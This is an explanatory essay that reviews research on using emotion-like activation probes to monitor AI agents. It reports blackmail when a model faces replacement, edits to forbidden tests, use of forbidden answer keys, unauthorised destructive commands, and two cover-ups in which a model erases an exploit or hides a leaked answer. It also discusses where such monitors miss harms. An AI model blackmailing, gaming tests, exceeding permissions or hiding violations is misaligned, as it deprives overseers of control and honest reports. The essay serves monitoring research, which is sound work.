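# Can Internal Affect-Like Signals Reliably Flag Rare Harmful Actions by Deployed AI?

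## What the signals are and what a monitor would do with them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and AI agents, turn text into lists of numbers and use them to choose the next piece of text. Some patterns in these numbers resemble emotions. One grows stronger in passages about desperate people and when a model keeps failing at a programming task. An affect-like signal is any measurable pattern of this kind, including patterns that resemble a sense of how a task is going. The term doesn't imply that the model feels anything.

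Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (April 2026) summarises research on the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and proposes that developers measure these patterns during training or deployment. A spike in the desperation or panic pattern "could serve as an early warning" of misbehaviour and prompt closer scrutiny of the model's output. The proposal draws on experiments in which the model blackmailed and cheated more often when researchers artificially strengthened the desperation pattern.

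Anthropic also argued that a general signal might work better than a watchlist of specific bad behaviours, because desperation can arise in many different situations, including ones that nobody thought to list. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) takes the watchlist approach, describing detectors for one behaviour, reward hacking, in which a model passes a task's tests by cheating instead of doing the task. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, also favour the general signal. They expect it to be most useful on long tasks at the edge of a model's ability, where failures pile up. The argument is plausible, but a pattern that appears in many situations will also appear in many harmless ones. Anthropic's post contains no figures on false alarms.

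Looking inside the model may reveal problems that its written output doesn't show. In some of Anthropic's experiments, strengthening the desperation pattern increased cheating while the written reasoning stayed composed and methodical. More recently, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less written reasoning to monitor.

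### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it computes a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model, and revises the list in a series of stages called layers. These numbers are the model's activations.

The list gives the coordinates of a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A direction in that space combines the numbers in fixed proportions. Many concepts have their own direction, and activations lie further along it when the text involves the concept. An emotion vector is a direction associated with one emotion concept, such as "desperate".

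An activation probe turns activations into a score. The simplest kind, a projection, multiplies each activation by the matching number in the direction and adds up the results. This takes a few thousand multiplications per token, which is negligible compared with generating the token.

Steering uses the same direction to intervene. The experimenter adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs, or subtracts one, and looks for a change in behaviour:

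$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha\,\hat{v}$$

Here $h_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$, $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ is the dose. A probe can show that a pattern accompanies a behaviour, and steering then tests whether the pattern helps to cause it.

### Making an emotion vector

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), the full paper behind Anthropic's post, starts with a list of 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate". For each emotion, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write one-paragraph stories about a character experiencing it, with 12 stories on each of 100 topics. This produced about 205,000 stories in all.

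They then ran the stories back through the model and recorded its activations. Within each story they averaged over all tokens from the 50th onward, since by then the emotion should be apparent. Averaging again over all the stories for emotion $e$ gives a list $m_e$. Much of what is in $m_e$ has nothing to do with the emotion: every text in the set is a short story with a character in it. So the researchers subtracted the mean across all the emotions, which cancels whatever the stories have in common:

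$$v_e = m_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{k=1}^{171} m_k$$

The emotion vectors still contained some contamination. To reduce it, the researchers recorded activations on emotionally neutral transcripts and found the principal components, the directions along which those activations vary most. They took enough components to account for half of the variation and removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along them. This removal smoothed some of the jitter from token to token, but the main findings held without this step.

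Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model has only two activations per token. The desperate stories average (5, 3) and the mean across all emotions is (3, 2), so the difference is (2, 1). If neutral text varies only in the second number, removing that component leaves (2, 0), and scaling it to length one gives (1, 0). A new token with activations (4, 7) then scores 4 for desperation, and a token with activations (1, 7) scores 1. Sofroniew and colleagues did the same kind of calculation, mostly at a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. Some researchers also divide the score by the length of the activation vector, which gives the cosine similarity, a number from −1 to 1.

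The same recipe can be applied to other models and to concepts other than emotions. *Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) applied it to three openly available models, Qwen3.6-27B, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B. The paper used 1,774 narratives in which a task, such as tuning a piano or recovering corrupted data, went either well or badly. None of the narratives involved cheating. Subtracting the average for tasks that went well from the average for tasks that went badly gave a direction that the paper calls task badness. In Qwen, emotion directions, mostly negative ones, make up 34% of this direction's squared length, and the rest concerns the state of the task.

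Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a similar signal in conversations they wrote, where a model must guess a hidden rule from feedback of +1 or −1. They compared the model's activations before and after the words that satisfy the rule. The resulting direction follows the model's confidence that it is on the right track. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues built a value axis for comparison and found it almost at right angles to their task badness vector, although one would expect the two to be roughly opposite. This is possibly because the two were constructed so differently. A vector's name is therefore a poor guide to what it measures, and anyone building a monitor on one has to test it.

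### Do the vectors track meaning?

Sofroniew and colleagues ran their vectors over a large collection of documents and confirmed that each scored highest on passages about the matching emotion. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because passages about grief share a vocabulary even when the word "grief" never appears, and a probe can sort them by that vocabulary alone. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried a similar sorting task with static word vectors, a much older technique that gives each word the same list of numbers in every context. Averaging the lists over a story discards word order. The stories covered 12 emotions, and their prompt forbade naming the emotion or using a synonym. The averages still did well, with an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen story about the emotion scores above a randomly chosen story that isn't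 about it; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A better check changes what a message implies while keeping its wording almost the same. Sofroniew and colleagues gave the model a message from a user who had taken Tylenol for back pain, and varied the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" score just before the model's reply increased and the "calm" score decreased. In another version, the user cheerfully reports feeling great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg. The "terrified" score was higher for the larger dose, but only in the later layers, after the model had combined the number with its context. The vocabulary and the user's tone were the same at both doses, so they can't explain the difference.

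Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues ran a comparable test on task badness. They showed each model a failing software test, followed by a sentence stating how many times the fix had failed and how many seconds the test had taken. The score rose with the number of failures, levelling off at around ten, but did not rise comparably with the number of seconds.

Steering experiments provide another kind of evidence. Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities and converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity's description raised its rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. Barenholtz accepts that static word vectors cannot be used to test the graded scenarios or the steering results, and thinks evidence about the model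 itself is most likely to be found in those two places.

*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) argues that the method cannot separate a representation of an emotion from a representation of the kind of situation that usually goes with it. None of these checks resolves that objection. It may not matter much for a monitor, because a pattern meaning "cornered, with no good options" would be as useful as one meaning "desperate", provided it came before harm. The paper also makes a more important point. People chose the 171 words, and any internal pattern at right angles to all 171 directions has a projection of zero on each of them, so it would not change the scores however strong it became.

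### A local signal

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the vectors are local. At each token, they track the emotion relevant to the current or upcoming text, so a high "desperate" score does not mean that the model has entered a lasting desperate state. While Claude writes a story, the scores follow the character's emotions. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the "desperate" score rose as the model processed emails from a frantic executive, before it had written anything. Anthropic repeats the caution in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the testing report published with the model), where the probes respond to emotion concepts for any character in the text, whether the assistant, the user or someone fictional.

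A monitor's scores therefore depend on where in the conversation it takes them. Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one a suitable reply would express. Scores at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation with scores at the token just before the reply (r = 0.11, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). Scores at the token before the reply correlated more strongly with scores over the first 20 tokens of the reply (r = 0.87) than scores at the end of the user's message did (r = 0.59). Eight prompts is a small sample, but the result favours scoring the model's own turns and ignoring the user's.

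Although the signals are local, they can still build up over a long task. Later layers carry emotional context forward into neutral text, and a model can draw on its activations at earlier tokens when it processes new ones. If an agent fails repeatedly, each new stretch of text concerns failure, and the scores can stay high. Anthropic's system card plots a rolling average over 500 or 2,000 tokens to show such trends. In one transcript, a command-line tool returned nothing over 847 attempts, and the smoothed "desperate" score rose gradually as the model tried increasingly strange workarounds. However, a wide window flattens brief spikes and makes a sustained rise slower to appear.

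### Counting a monitor's mistakes

A monitor computes a score at each token, combines the scores over a window and raises an alarm when the result passes a threshold. To judge a monitor, we test it on runs whose outcomes we already know. A run is one complete task that a model carries out as an agent, often in many steps. The table gives invented counts for 1,000 test runs.

| | Harmful action | No harmful action | Total |
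|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| No alarm | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of runs that contain the harmful action (100 of 1,000, or 10%). Sensitivity is the share of harmful runs that raise an alarm (80 of 100, or 80%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless runs that raise an alarm (90 of 900, or 10%). Precision is the share of alarms that are true (80 of 170, or 47%). More than half of the alarms in this table are false even though the false-positive rate is 10%, because that rate is a share of harmless runs, not of alarms. The two measures are easy to confuse.

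Lowering the threshold catches more of the harmful runs but sets off more false alarms. Research papers often report AUROC, which summarises this trade-off over all possible thresholds and is convenient for comparing probes. But AUROC doesn't account for the base rate, and two probes with the same AUROC can perform very differently at the strict threshold a busy service would need. If a service handles 1,000,000 runs a day and 10 of them contain a serious harmful action, the base rate is 0.001%. That is ten thousand times lower than in the table, and precision falls steeply when harm is that rare.

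### Three tests for an early warning

Whether affect-like signals can reliably flag rare harmful actions comes down to three questions.

To give early warning, the signal must come before the harm. A signal that appears while the agent is already sending a blackmail email may still help an investigator, but it comes too late to be a warning. The vectors track the current and upcoming text, so we can't assume they would give useful lead time.

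Enough of the alarms must be true, because a person or another system has to act on each one. How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what an alarm triggers and how much harm a missed case would do.

A monitor's performance may not last, because developers replace models and users bring new tasks. Further training can also alter the activations, so a threshold set on one version of a model may be wrong for the next. Anthropic found that the later stages of Claude Sonnet 4.5's training raised the activation of its "broody" and "gloomy" emotion vectors and lowered that of "enthusiastic" and "exasperated".

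## Does the signal rise before a harmful action?

Researchers have linked affect-like signals to harmful actions in three ways. They have measured a signal during misbehaviour and found it high, steered models with it and changed how often they misbehave, and recorded it in unsteered runs to see whether it rises before the harm. Only the third method tests what a monitor would do, because a monitor has to use signals that arise without steering to identify runs that are about to go wrong.

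The other evidence can mislead a designer, because the signal may be just as high in harmless runs, and a pattern that produces blackmail when a researcher amplifies it may never become that strong on its own.

### Steering toward desperation

The best-known steering results come from Anthropic. In its blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at a fictional company. Alex learns from the company's emails that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. Adding the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, according to Jhaveri and colleagues, and adding the "calm" vector lowered it. The released version rarely blackmails anyone in this test.

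The reward-hacking test used programming tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet. Jhaveri and colleagues report that steering toward desperation raised the rate of cheating from 5% to 70%. Steering toward calm again reduced the cheating.

These effects are large, but the effects of other emotion vectors were less simple. Moderate steering with the "anger" vector increased blackmail, while strong steering led the model to expose the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. Subtracting the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. So more distress doesn't always mean more danger, and the next section covers harms that occur without distress.

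Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, steered models along a different direction, one associated with pain. Models that had chosen to harm the user in 0–4% of trials did so in 25–75% when steered, as Jhaveri and colleagues report. Without steering, the model never took the harmful option, even in contexts that raised its score on the same direction. The steering result therefore doesn't show that a pain monitor would predict harm in unsteered models. Tagliabue and colleagues also allow that the steering may simply overload the models' decision-making.

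### What happened before Qwen cheated

Anthropic describes how the "desperate" score changed in runs without steering. In one, Claude had to write a function that would add up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time limit. The score was low during the first attempt and rose after each failure. It spiked when the model considered a shortcut that worked only because the test inputs shared a mathematical property, and fell once the shortcut had passed the tests. In the blackmail test, the score spiked while the model reasoned that "only 7 minutes remain" and decided to blackmail, then returned to normal as the model went back to routine emails.

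In both cases the signal rose before the harmful action, which is encouraging. But each is a single example, chosen because something went wrong, and each signal rose most sharply when the model was already reasoning about the harmful action. Designing a monitor also requires knowing how often the signal rises without a harmful action following.

Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues (November 2026) provide the most direct test of whether the signal rises before a harmful action, using their task badness direction. To build it, they prompted each model to write stories that conveyed how the work was going only through specifics, such as what the character had tried and how much money was left. The prompt ruled out emotional content and summaries like "this is a disaster". Since no story mentions cheating, a high score before a cheat can't come from a match with examples of cheating, and has to reflect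 something about the struggle that leads up to it.

The main test used ImpossibleBench, a benchmark that takes real software problems and gives the model contradictory tests, so no honest fix can pass. The model should report the contradiction, and the instructions forbid editing the tests, but models often edit them anyway. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues collected 48 runs in which Qwen3.6-27B cheated and 48 in which it didn't, plus 20 runs on a solvable version of the task. They lined up the cheating runs at the turn (one step of reasoning and acting) where the model first changed a test file. Honest runs have no such turn, so they lined those up at the median turn from the cheating runs.

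The score is a percentage of the length of the model's activation vector. Over the ten turns before a cheat, the average rose from about 3.8% to 6.1%. In the honest runs, it rose by 0.2% over the matching period. The two averages diverged about five turns before the cheat. The score peaked at 6.5% just after the first test edit, as the model reasoned about changing files it had been told not to change. By the last three turns of the run, it had fallen to 0.8%, close to its level on the solvable task. In the honest runs, where the model was still failing, the score ended at 5.6%.

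Averages can hide a lot of variation between runs, so Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also scored each run separately. The score was the average over the three turns before the cheat minus the average from ten to twenty turns before it. It was positive in 85% of the cheating runs and separated cheating runs from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.77, where 0.5 would be guessing. The emotional part of the direction did slightly better alone (0.80) than the part about the state of the task (0.75), but with 96 runs these differences are too small to rely on.

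The two group averages separate five turns before the cheat, but the 0.77 figure is for individual runs and uses the three turns immediately before the cheat. It would presumably be lower if measured five turns before.

The researchers also needed hindsight to compute the rise, because they had to know when the cheat happened. They compared the rise with that at one matched moment in each honest run. A live monitor would have to compute it at every turn, and a run of 50 turns would give it dozens of chances to raise a false alarm. The experiment shows that the signal carries information about the cheat before it happens, but it doesn't give the error rate of a working monitor. A later section explains what an AUROC of 0.77 would mean in deployment.

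### Why a rise may work better than a level

The simplest monitor would raise an alarm whenever task badness passed a fixed level. If that level were set where Qwen's cheating runs cheated, the monitor would also flag the 73% of honest runs that reached it at some point.

Comparing a run with its own past avoids part of this trouble. If $s_t$ is the score at turn $t$, the rise that Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues measured is

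$$\Delta_t = \operatorname{mean}(s_{t-3},\dots,s_{t-1}) - \operatorname{mean}(s_{t-20},\dots,s_{t-10})$$

Suppose the signal starts at 2% in one run and climbs to 5% before the model cheats, while in another run it stays between 5% and 6% and the model never cheats. A fixed threshold of 5% flags both runs, but a rule that looks for a rise of at least 2 points flags only the first. Runs can start at different levels for reasons unrelated to cheating, such as a gloomy bug report or a codebase full of error messages, and measuring the rise removes whatever stays constant within a run. In the typical cheating run in the Qwen data, the signal was higher at the cheat than at 95% of earlier turns, even though it had been just as high in many honest runs.

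Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues compare this to students taking an exam. Students who feel the exam is going steadily worse are more likely to cheat, but they start with different levels of distress, so no single level identifies those who will cheat.

The formula for detecting a rise needs about twenty turns of history, so it cannot score a short run. This hardly mattered in ImpossibleBench, because Qwen worked for a long time before cheating. On one task where the timing was measured, the median cheat came at turn 45. Many deployed tasks end well before that. The formula also misses runs in which the signal starts high and stays there.

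### How much of the cheating does the signal cause?

If task badness helps cause cheating, it is more likely to keep predicting it on untested tasks. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues tested whether it does by steering Qwen. On one task, subtracting the task-badness direction, scaled to a quarter of the activations' length, cut the cheating rate from 97% to 39%. On another task, adding the direction at the same scale raised the rate from 41% to 87%.

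They also subtracted other directions from Qwen on the first task, all at the same dose.

| Direction subtracted | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 97% |
| Task badness | 39% |
| Emotional part of task badness | 33% |
| Remaining part of task badness | 70% |
| Desperation | 64% |
| Hard task with steady progress | 77% |
| Impossible task | 80% |
| Nostalgia | 83% |

A random direction did not change the rate. The nostalgia vector lowered it by 14 points, although nostalgia has no obvious connection with failing tests. Some of any emotion vector's effect may therefore have little to do with the particular emotion, which makes the desperation vector's 33-point reduction look less impressive.

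At these doses the steered model still recognised that the tests contradicted each other, but steering changed how long it kept trying honest fixes. With task badness subtracted, the runs that still ended in cheating did so at a median of turn 62 instead of 45. Doubling the dose removed cheating altogether, but for a bad reason. In 13 of 20 runs the model reported that the test had passed, even straight after a message that it had failed. Judged by the cheating rate alone, this would look like the best result in the experiment.

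It is less clear whether the direction matters at its natural strength. Before a cheat, the score rises by 2.3% of the activations' length, whereas the steering dose was 25%, about ten times as much. Smaller doses had smaller effects. Half the dose lowered cheating on the first task only from 97% to 83%, although it raised cheating on the second from 41% to 75%. If the effect on the second task shrank in proportion to the dose, which nobody has tested, the natural rise would add about six percentage points to the rate of cheating. The direction would then contribute to cheating, but other factors would matter more in determining whether a run ends in it.

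Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues similarly conclude that natural variation in this direction probably accounts for only part of the cheating. They add that their experiment may understate the natural state's influence, because they steered at a single layer while the natural state may be present at many layers at once. Large steering strengths are common in this kind of work. Anthropic measures steering strength the same way in its full paper, and used a strength of half the activations' typical length in its experiment on the model's preferences between activities.

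A signal doesn't have to cause harmful actions to be useful for monitoring them. A barometer predicts storms without causing them because air pressure and storms have a stable relationship. Tests on other tasks and models are needed to show whether task badness and cheating do too.

### Other models and other ways to cheat

Other models only partly matched Qwen's pattern, and Gemma-4-31B came closest. On ImpossibleBench, its task badness score rose before the cheat in 46 cheating runs and was higher than in 49 runs that failed honestly. The gap at the cheat was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, smaller than in Qwen. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal variance, that gap would correspond to an AUROC of roughly 0.68. Steering raised the cheating rate from 42% to 56% or lowered it to 20%, depending on the dose and its sign.

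On a second benchmark, CheatBench, the signal in Gemma gave no early warning. The model had to write a business document for a client, and a reviewer kept rejecting it as worse than a competitor's version. Each review included the location of the competitor's file, and opening and copying that file counted as cheating. The signal separated the 43 cheating runs from the 72 honest ones only at the moment of the cheat. Most of the cheaters opened the file after at most one rejection, so pressure had little time to build. Steering also had no clear effect. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues note that the instructions never plainly forbade using the file, and suggest that task badness drives cheating only when the model treats what it is doing as cheating. This explanation fits the results but rests on one benchmark. If it is right, a monitor would be weakest where the rules are vague.

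The result for GPT-OSS-20B is the most discouraging. The researchers gave it programming contest problems along with a function named zzz that returned the right answer, and told it to solve the problems without help. Its 14 cheating runs scored higher on task badness than the 46 runs with honest solutions, but not higher than the 40 runs with honest failures. The score was high throughout the cheating runs and did not rise before the cheat. In this model the signal tracks failure, so a monitor built on it would flag struggling runs whether or not the model was about to cheat. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues suggest that the signal behaves differently in Qwen because Qwen reasons at length between attempts, while GPT-OSS makes tool calls with little reasoning.

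Steering GPT-OSS by subtracting task badness lowered cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but one of two random directions lowered it further, to 1 run in 146. That random direction made the model write about three times as much and solve more of the problems honestly, so it had less reason to cheat. The drop to 4.0% is therefore not evidence about task badness.

Qwen's score also rose before it cheated on the same contest problems, but only five runs contained a cheat. The evidence for a clear rise before cheating therefore comes mainly from one model on one benchmark, with moderate support from Gemma.

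### What rejection does to Gemma 3 27B

Jhaveri and colleagues (October 2026) put a model under pressure and then gave it a chance to misbehave, rather than collecting runs that had ended badly and looking back through them.

The first experiment tested whether rejection alone has an effect. Gemma 3 27B answered ordinary requests, and after each answer the user said it was still wrong and told Gemma to think harder. After four rejections, another AI model rated the frustration in Gemma's final reply at 4.58 out of 10, against 0.33 in matched conversations without rejection. Frustration rose in all 12 scenarios. The internal signals also moved toward distress, though they didn't all peak in the same situations. The desperation probe, for instance, scored highest when the user was in a crisis and had rejected nothing.

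The main experiment used 72 new scenarios. In each, the model received up to seven rejections, or the same number of neutral replies, and then had a chance to break a rule. It could open a forbidden answer key, claim to have solved an impossible puzzle, agree with a false statement or quit. It misbehaved 49% of the time after seven neutral replies and 65% of the time after seven rejections. Almost all of the increase came from the answer key, which the model opened 38 percentage points more often. In one run, the model said it had run out of logical approaches and then wrote, "I will now use the file-reading tool to access the answer key."

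This result is useful for monitoring because Jhaveri and colleagues took the probe scores from the reply just before the opportunity to misbehave appeared. They had trained the probes on unrelated accounts of setbacks, with no examples of rule-breaking. The frustration and desperation scores both predicted misbehaviour, even among runs with the same number of rejections. The rating of frustration in the model's written reply did not predict it, which is some support for looking inside the model.

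The effect is modest. Each standard-deviation increase on either probe raised the log-odds of misbehaviour by 0.27, which multiplies the odds by 1.31. A run with an even chance of misbehaviour would go from 50% to about 57%. An effect this small can slightly improve an estimate of risk, but it cannot identify which runs will go wrong. Jhaveri and colleagues also added some of the statistical controls during the analysis, so the finding needs a fresh test.

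Steering did not reproduce the increase. Adding the desperation direction lowered misbehaviour by 4 percentage points, about as much as adding a random direction. The doses were small, and Jhaveri and colleagues count this as weak evidence against a causal role. The result still contrasts with Anthropic's, where steering toward desperation had large effects on a different model. The rule-breaking also stayed within the kind of situation that produced it. After a string of rejections, the model was no worse than usual at finding and fixing an arithmetic error. Fine-tuning the model to be less frustrated also changed its behaviour, a result covered in the later section on training.

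### How much warning is there?

Other researchers have measured lead time more precisely, but they used activation probes trained on the harmful act itself, not affect-like signals. Their results give an idea of how early a model's activations can predict what it will do.

*Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (Raghav, 2026) placed two agents in a shared workspace. One held a secret, such as a password-like token, under orders never to share it. The other asked for it over up to 20 rounds. The first agent often refused several times and then gave in. Before each of the first agent's calls, a probe read the activations at the last token of the input, before the model wrote anything. A call is a single request to the model, which ends in a message or a tool call. Raghav then tested how well the probe's score predicted events in the near and distant future. The table gives the AUROC on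 scenario types that were not in the probe's training data.

| Question | Qwen3-32B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Will this call leak the secret? | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| Will the next call leak it? | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Will it leak in this round or the next? | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Will it ever leak? | 0.53 | 0.61 |

The probe is excellent at the last moment but mediocre one step earlier. It did barely better than chance at predicting whether Qwen would ever leak the secret. Even the figures for the next call may overstate its predictive ability. In GPT-OSS, the probe's next-call predictions mostly reflected that the agent had just opened the file containing the secret, and a simple check for that event did about as well.

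For these figures, Raghav compared each call only with calls from the same scenario and round, so a probe couldn't score higher just by learning that some scenarios are riskier or that leaks tend to come early. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues also matched their honest runs by turn, but their 0.77 isn't directly comparable with the 0.75 in the table.

*The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2026) found the same pattern with unauthorised actions. The study used pairs of tasks that were identical except for one fact, such as a line in a policy, which determined whether the agent had permission to act. Just after the agent read that fact, a probe forecast a later violation with an AUROC of only 0.58. Once the agent had finished reasoning and was about to issue the command, the AUROC was 0.94. By then the agent had written out its plan, and monitors that read its text matched the probe or slightly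 beat it. The probe outperformed those monitors only earlier, when its own forecasts were weak.

Results are similar in the blackmail scenario, where Gemma 3 12B blackmails in about two-thirds of runs on an identical prompt. When its reasoning first mentions the affair as leverage, a probe can't predict whether the run will end in blackmail. By the end of the reasoning, the probe's AUROC is about 0.74. Adding or subtracting the probe's direction barely changes the blackmail rate, while steering with a "desperate versus calm" direction can lower it from 67% to 13% or raise it to 80%, with the text still mostly coherent. Again, the best direction for prediction need not be the best one for steering. These figures come from 15 to 20 runs per condition.

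The signal may come late for a reason other than poor probes. When a language model has several plausible ways to continue, the choice is partly chance, so the same prompt can lead to blackmail in one run and a polite email in the next. Until the text has committed the model to a course, the activations may hold little information about the outcome, and a better probe couldn't recover information that isn't there. Before then, a signal can show at most that a harmful action is more likely than usual. Task badness seems to do no more than this in Qwen, where it marks several turns in which a cheat is more likely.

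Whether a short warning is enough depends on how the service runs its agents. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) reports that activations often reveal reward hacking while the visible text still looks harmless or ambiguous. A few seconds' warning is enough for software that can hold a command before it takes effect, but it helps a human reviewer who opens the case an hour later only if the system has kept the agent waiting. Five turns of rising task badness would leave time for a slower check, but the alarm would be much less certain.

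## Harmful actions the signal misses, and harmless ones that set it off

In most of the harmful runs described so far, the model was under pressure because a fix kept failing, a user kept rejecting its answers, or another system was about to replace it. A desperation monitor suits these cases. But an agent can also do damage while its work is going smoothly, and many agents struggle without doing anything wrong.

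### Destruction without distress

The clearest evidence of missed harms comes from the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners. The company's researchers collected coding sessions in which the model, without permission, took actions that were hard to undo, such as deleting files, overwriting another developer's work, or changing a live database when the user had only asked for a diagnosis. They cut each transcript just before the destructive step and had the model generate new continuations, with and without steering.

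Steering toward "peaceful" or "relaxed" made destructive actions more common, while steering toward frustration or paranoia made them less common. The vectors seemed to work by changing whether the model reasoned before acting. It was less likely to take a destructive action when it reasoned first, and the positive vectors made it skip that reasoning more often.

The pattern was the same without steering. Just before a destructive action, positive emotion vectors were on average more active, and negative ones less active, than in similar transcripts where the model paused to think. A desperation alarm would therefore tend to score lower just before a destructive action than in those other transcripts.

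An alarm that responds to calm instead probably wouldn't work either. When Anthropic classified the emotional tone of Claude's replies on its chat service, 40.6% of conversations were positive and 52.4% neutral, so an alarm for contentment would go off constantly. The researchers also compared destructive steps with turns where the model stopped to think, rather than with harmless steps taken just as quickly, so the calm signal may show only that the model is about to act. The results are averages from an early version of one model, with no error rates for individual runs.

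In the same model, the "desperate" score did rise before some reward hacks. In one task, the model had to prove an algebraic inequality that cannot be proved. The score climbed as honest attempts failed, then dropped when the model settled for a trivial case with the free variables set to zero. The model reworked this approach 56 times, and the score spiked again when it briefly expressed doubt that the approach would work. By the end, the "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores were rising as the model confidently presented an incorrect proof, so a monitor that checked the scores only at the final answer would have missed the earlier desperation.

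Mythos Preview therefore showed negative signals before one kind of harm and positive signals before another. A single "distress" score can't cover both.

### Two cover-ups with no emotion scores

Anthropic also found a few sessions in which early versions of Mythos Preview broke a rule and then hid the violation. The company published two examples and has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

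In one case, the model lacked permission to edit some files. It found a way to insert code into a configuration file so that the code would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have, and called the approach "sneaky". It then made the code erase itself after running, and explained in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean.

In the other case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing its source. It also widened the uncertainty range around the number, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

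The researchers studied both sessions with two other tools. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks a model's activations into components, called features, which often match recognisable concepts. An activation verbaliser is a version of the model trained to describe the activations at a single token in plain English, although it can invent details. In the database session, no worrying features were active during the overly broad search, which suggests that it was an accident. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion followed as the model chose its range of uncertainty. In the permissions session, the verbaliser's descriptions moved from excitement about the exploit to "cleanup to avoid detection".

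Anthropic published no emotion-vector scores for either session. This is a serious gap in the evidence on emotion-based monitors, because deliberate concealment is one of the most important behaviours for a monitor to catch.

### Emotions or situations?

In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (April 2026), the Cambridge cosmologist Hiranya Peiris gives two explanations for these results. One is Anthropic's view that the vectors track functional emotions, which are internal patterns that influence a model's behaviour much as emotions influence a person's. The other is that the model represents its situation, including how many options remain, whether anyone is watching and whether an action can be undone. On this account, an emotion vector picks up part of that representation because people describe such situations in emotional language.

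If the vectors track functional emotions, a monitor for desperation should catch harms that desperation drives, and developers can cover other harms by monitoring other emotions. If the vectors are instead only a partial reflection of the situation, some dangerous situations may barely affect them, whichever emotions developers choose. Peiris suspects that hiding a known violation is one such situation.

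Some of Peiris's evidence comes from the destructive coding sessions, where steering toward "perfectionist", a personality trait, had the same effect as steering toward paranoia, an emotion. This makes sense if both put the model in a situation that calls for care. Peiris also points to the failed proof, where "satisfied" rose although the model had achieved nothing. The model's situation had changed because it now had a path to follow. I find this less persuasive as evidence against functional emotions, because people are often satisfied with wrong answers.

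The best defense of functional emotions begins with steering. In one blackmail scenario, Anthropic found that adding a small amount of the "calm" vector cut the blackmail rate from 22% to zero, while subtracting the same amount raised it to 66%. This result doesn't settle the matter, because Peiris can answer that steering still works with a vector that is only a shadow of the situation, as long as the two are closely correlated.

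Negative emotions can precede some harms and prevent others because they affect behavior differently, as fear and anger do in people. In the blackmail test, adding "happy" and adding "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect didn't depend simply on whether the emotion was pleasant. Subtracting "nervous" made the model blackmail confidently, with few moral reservations. Nervousness seems to have restrained the model there, much as paranoia did in the coding sessions, while desperation pushed it to act.

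Peiris objects that an account is hard to disprove if it can assign a different emotion to each kind of harm. Such an account also weakens one reason Anthropic favoured emotion vectors, which was that a general signal might catch harms nobody had listed. If each kind of harm has its own emotional signature, developers must know about a harm before they can choose which emotion to monitor, so they still need a watchlist.

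### The proposed test

Peiris proposes running the emotion probes on the two cover-ups. If the emotion scores stay flat while the concealment features are strongly active, the emotion vectors don't capture the part of the model's state that matters. The permissions session is especially useful because it has two phases, the exploit and the cover-up. Peiris expects functional emotions to persist through both. If the vectors only reflect the situation, their scores should go flat or neutral once the concealment begins.

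The reverse check is to look for features linked to reward hacking in runs where the model keeps failing. If those features become active before or as the "desperate" score rises, Peiris would treat desperation as a by-product of the situation rather than the cause of the hack.

Peiris asks for a comparison of the concealment features with the emotion vectors, which needs no new runs. Anthropic made this comparison for its feature for "unsafe and risky code" and found that the ten closest emotion vectors were all negative and intense. The top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a cosine similarity of 0.13, so each accounts for less than 2% of the feature's squared length. The same comparison for the concealment features would be informative, but it couldn't replace the emotion scores, because two directions can be almost at right angles and still become active at the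 same moments.

For someone building a monitor, the scores matter more than the theory. If the scores were flat, the monitor would have missed both cover-ups, whatever the explanation. High scores would be encouraging, but two sessions, with no matched honest sessions for comparison, can't show that a monitor would distinguish cover-ups from ordinary work.

### What later system cards add

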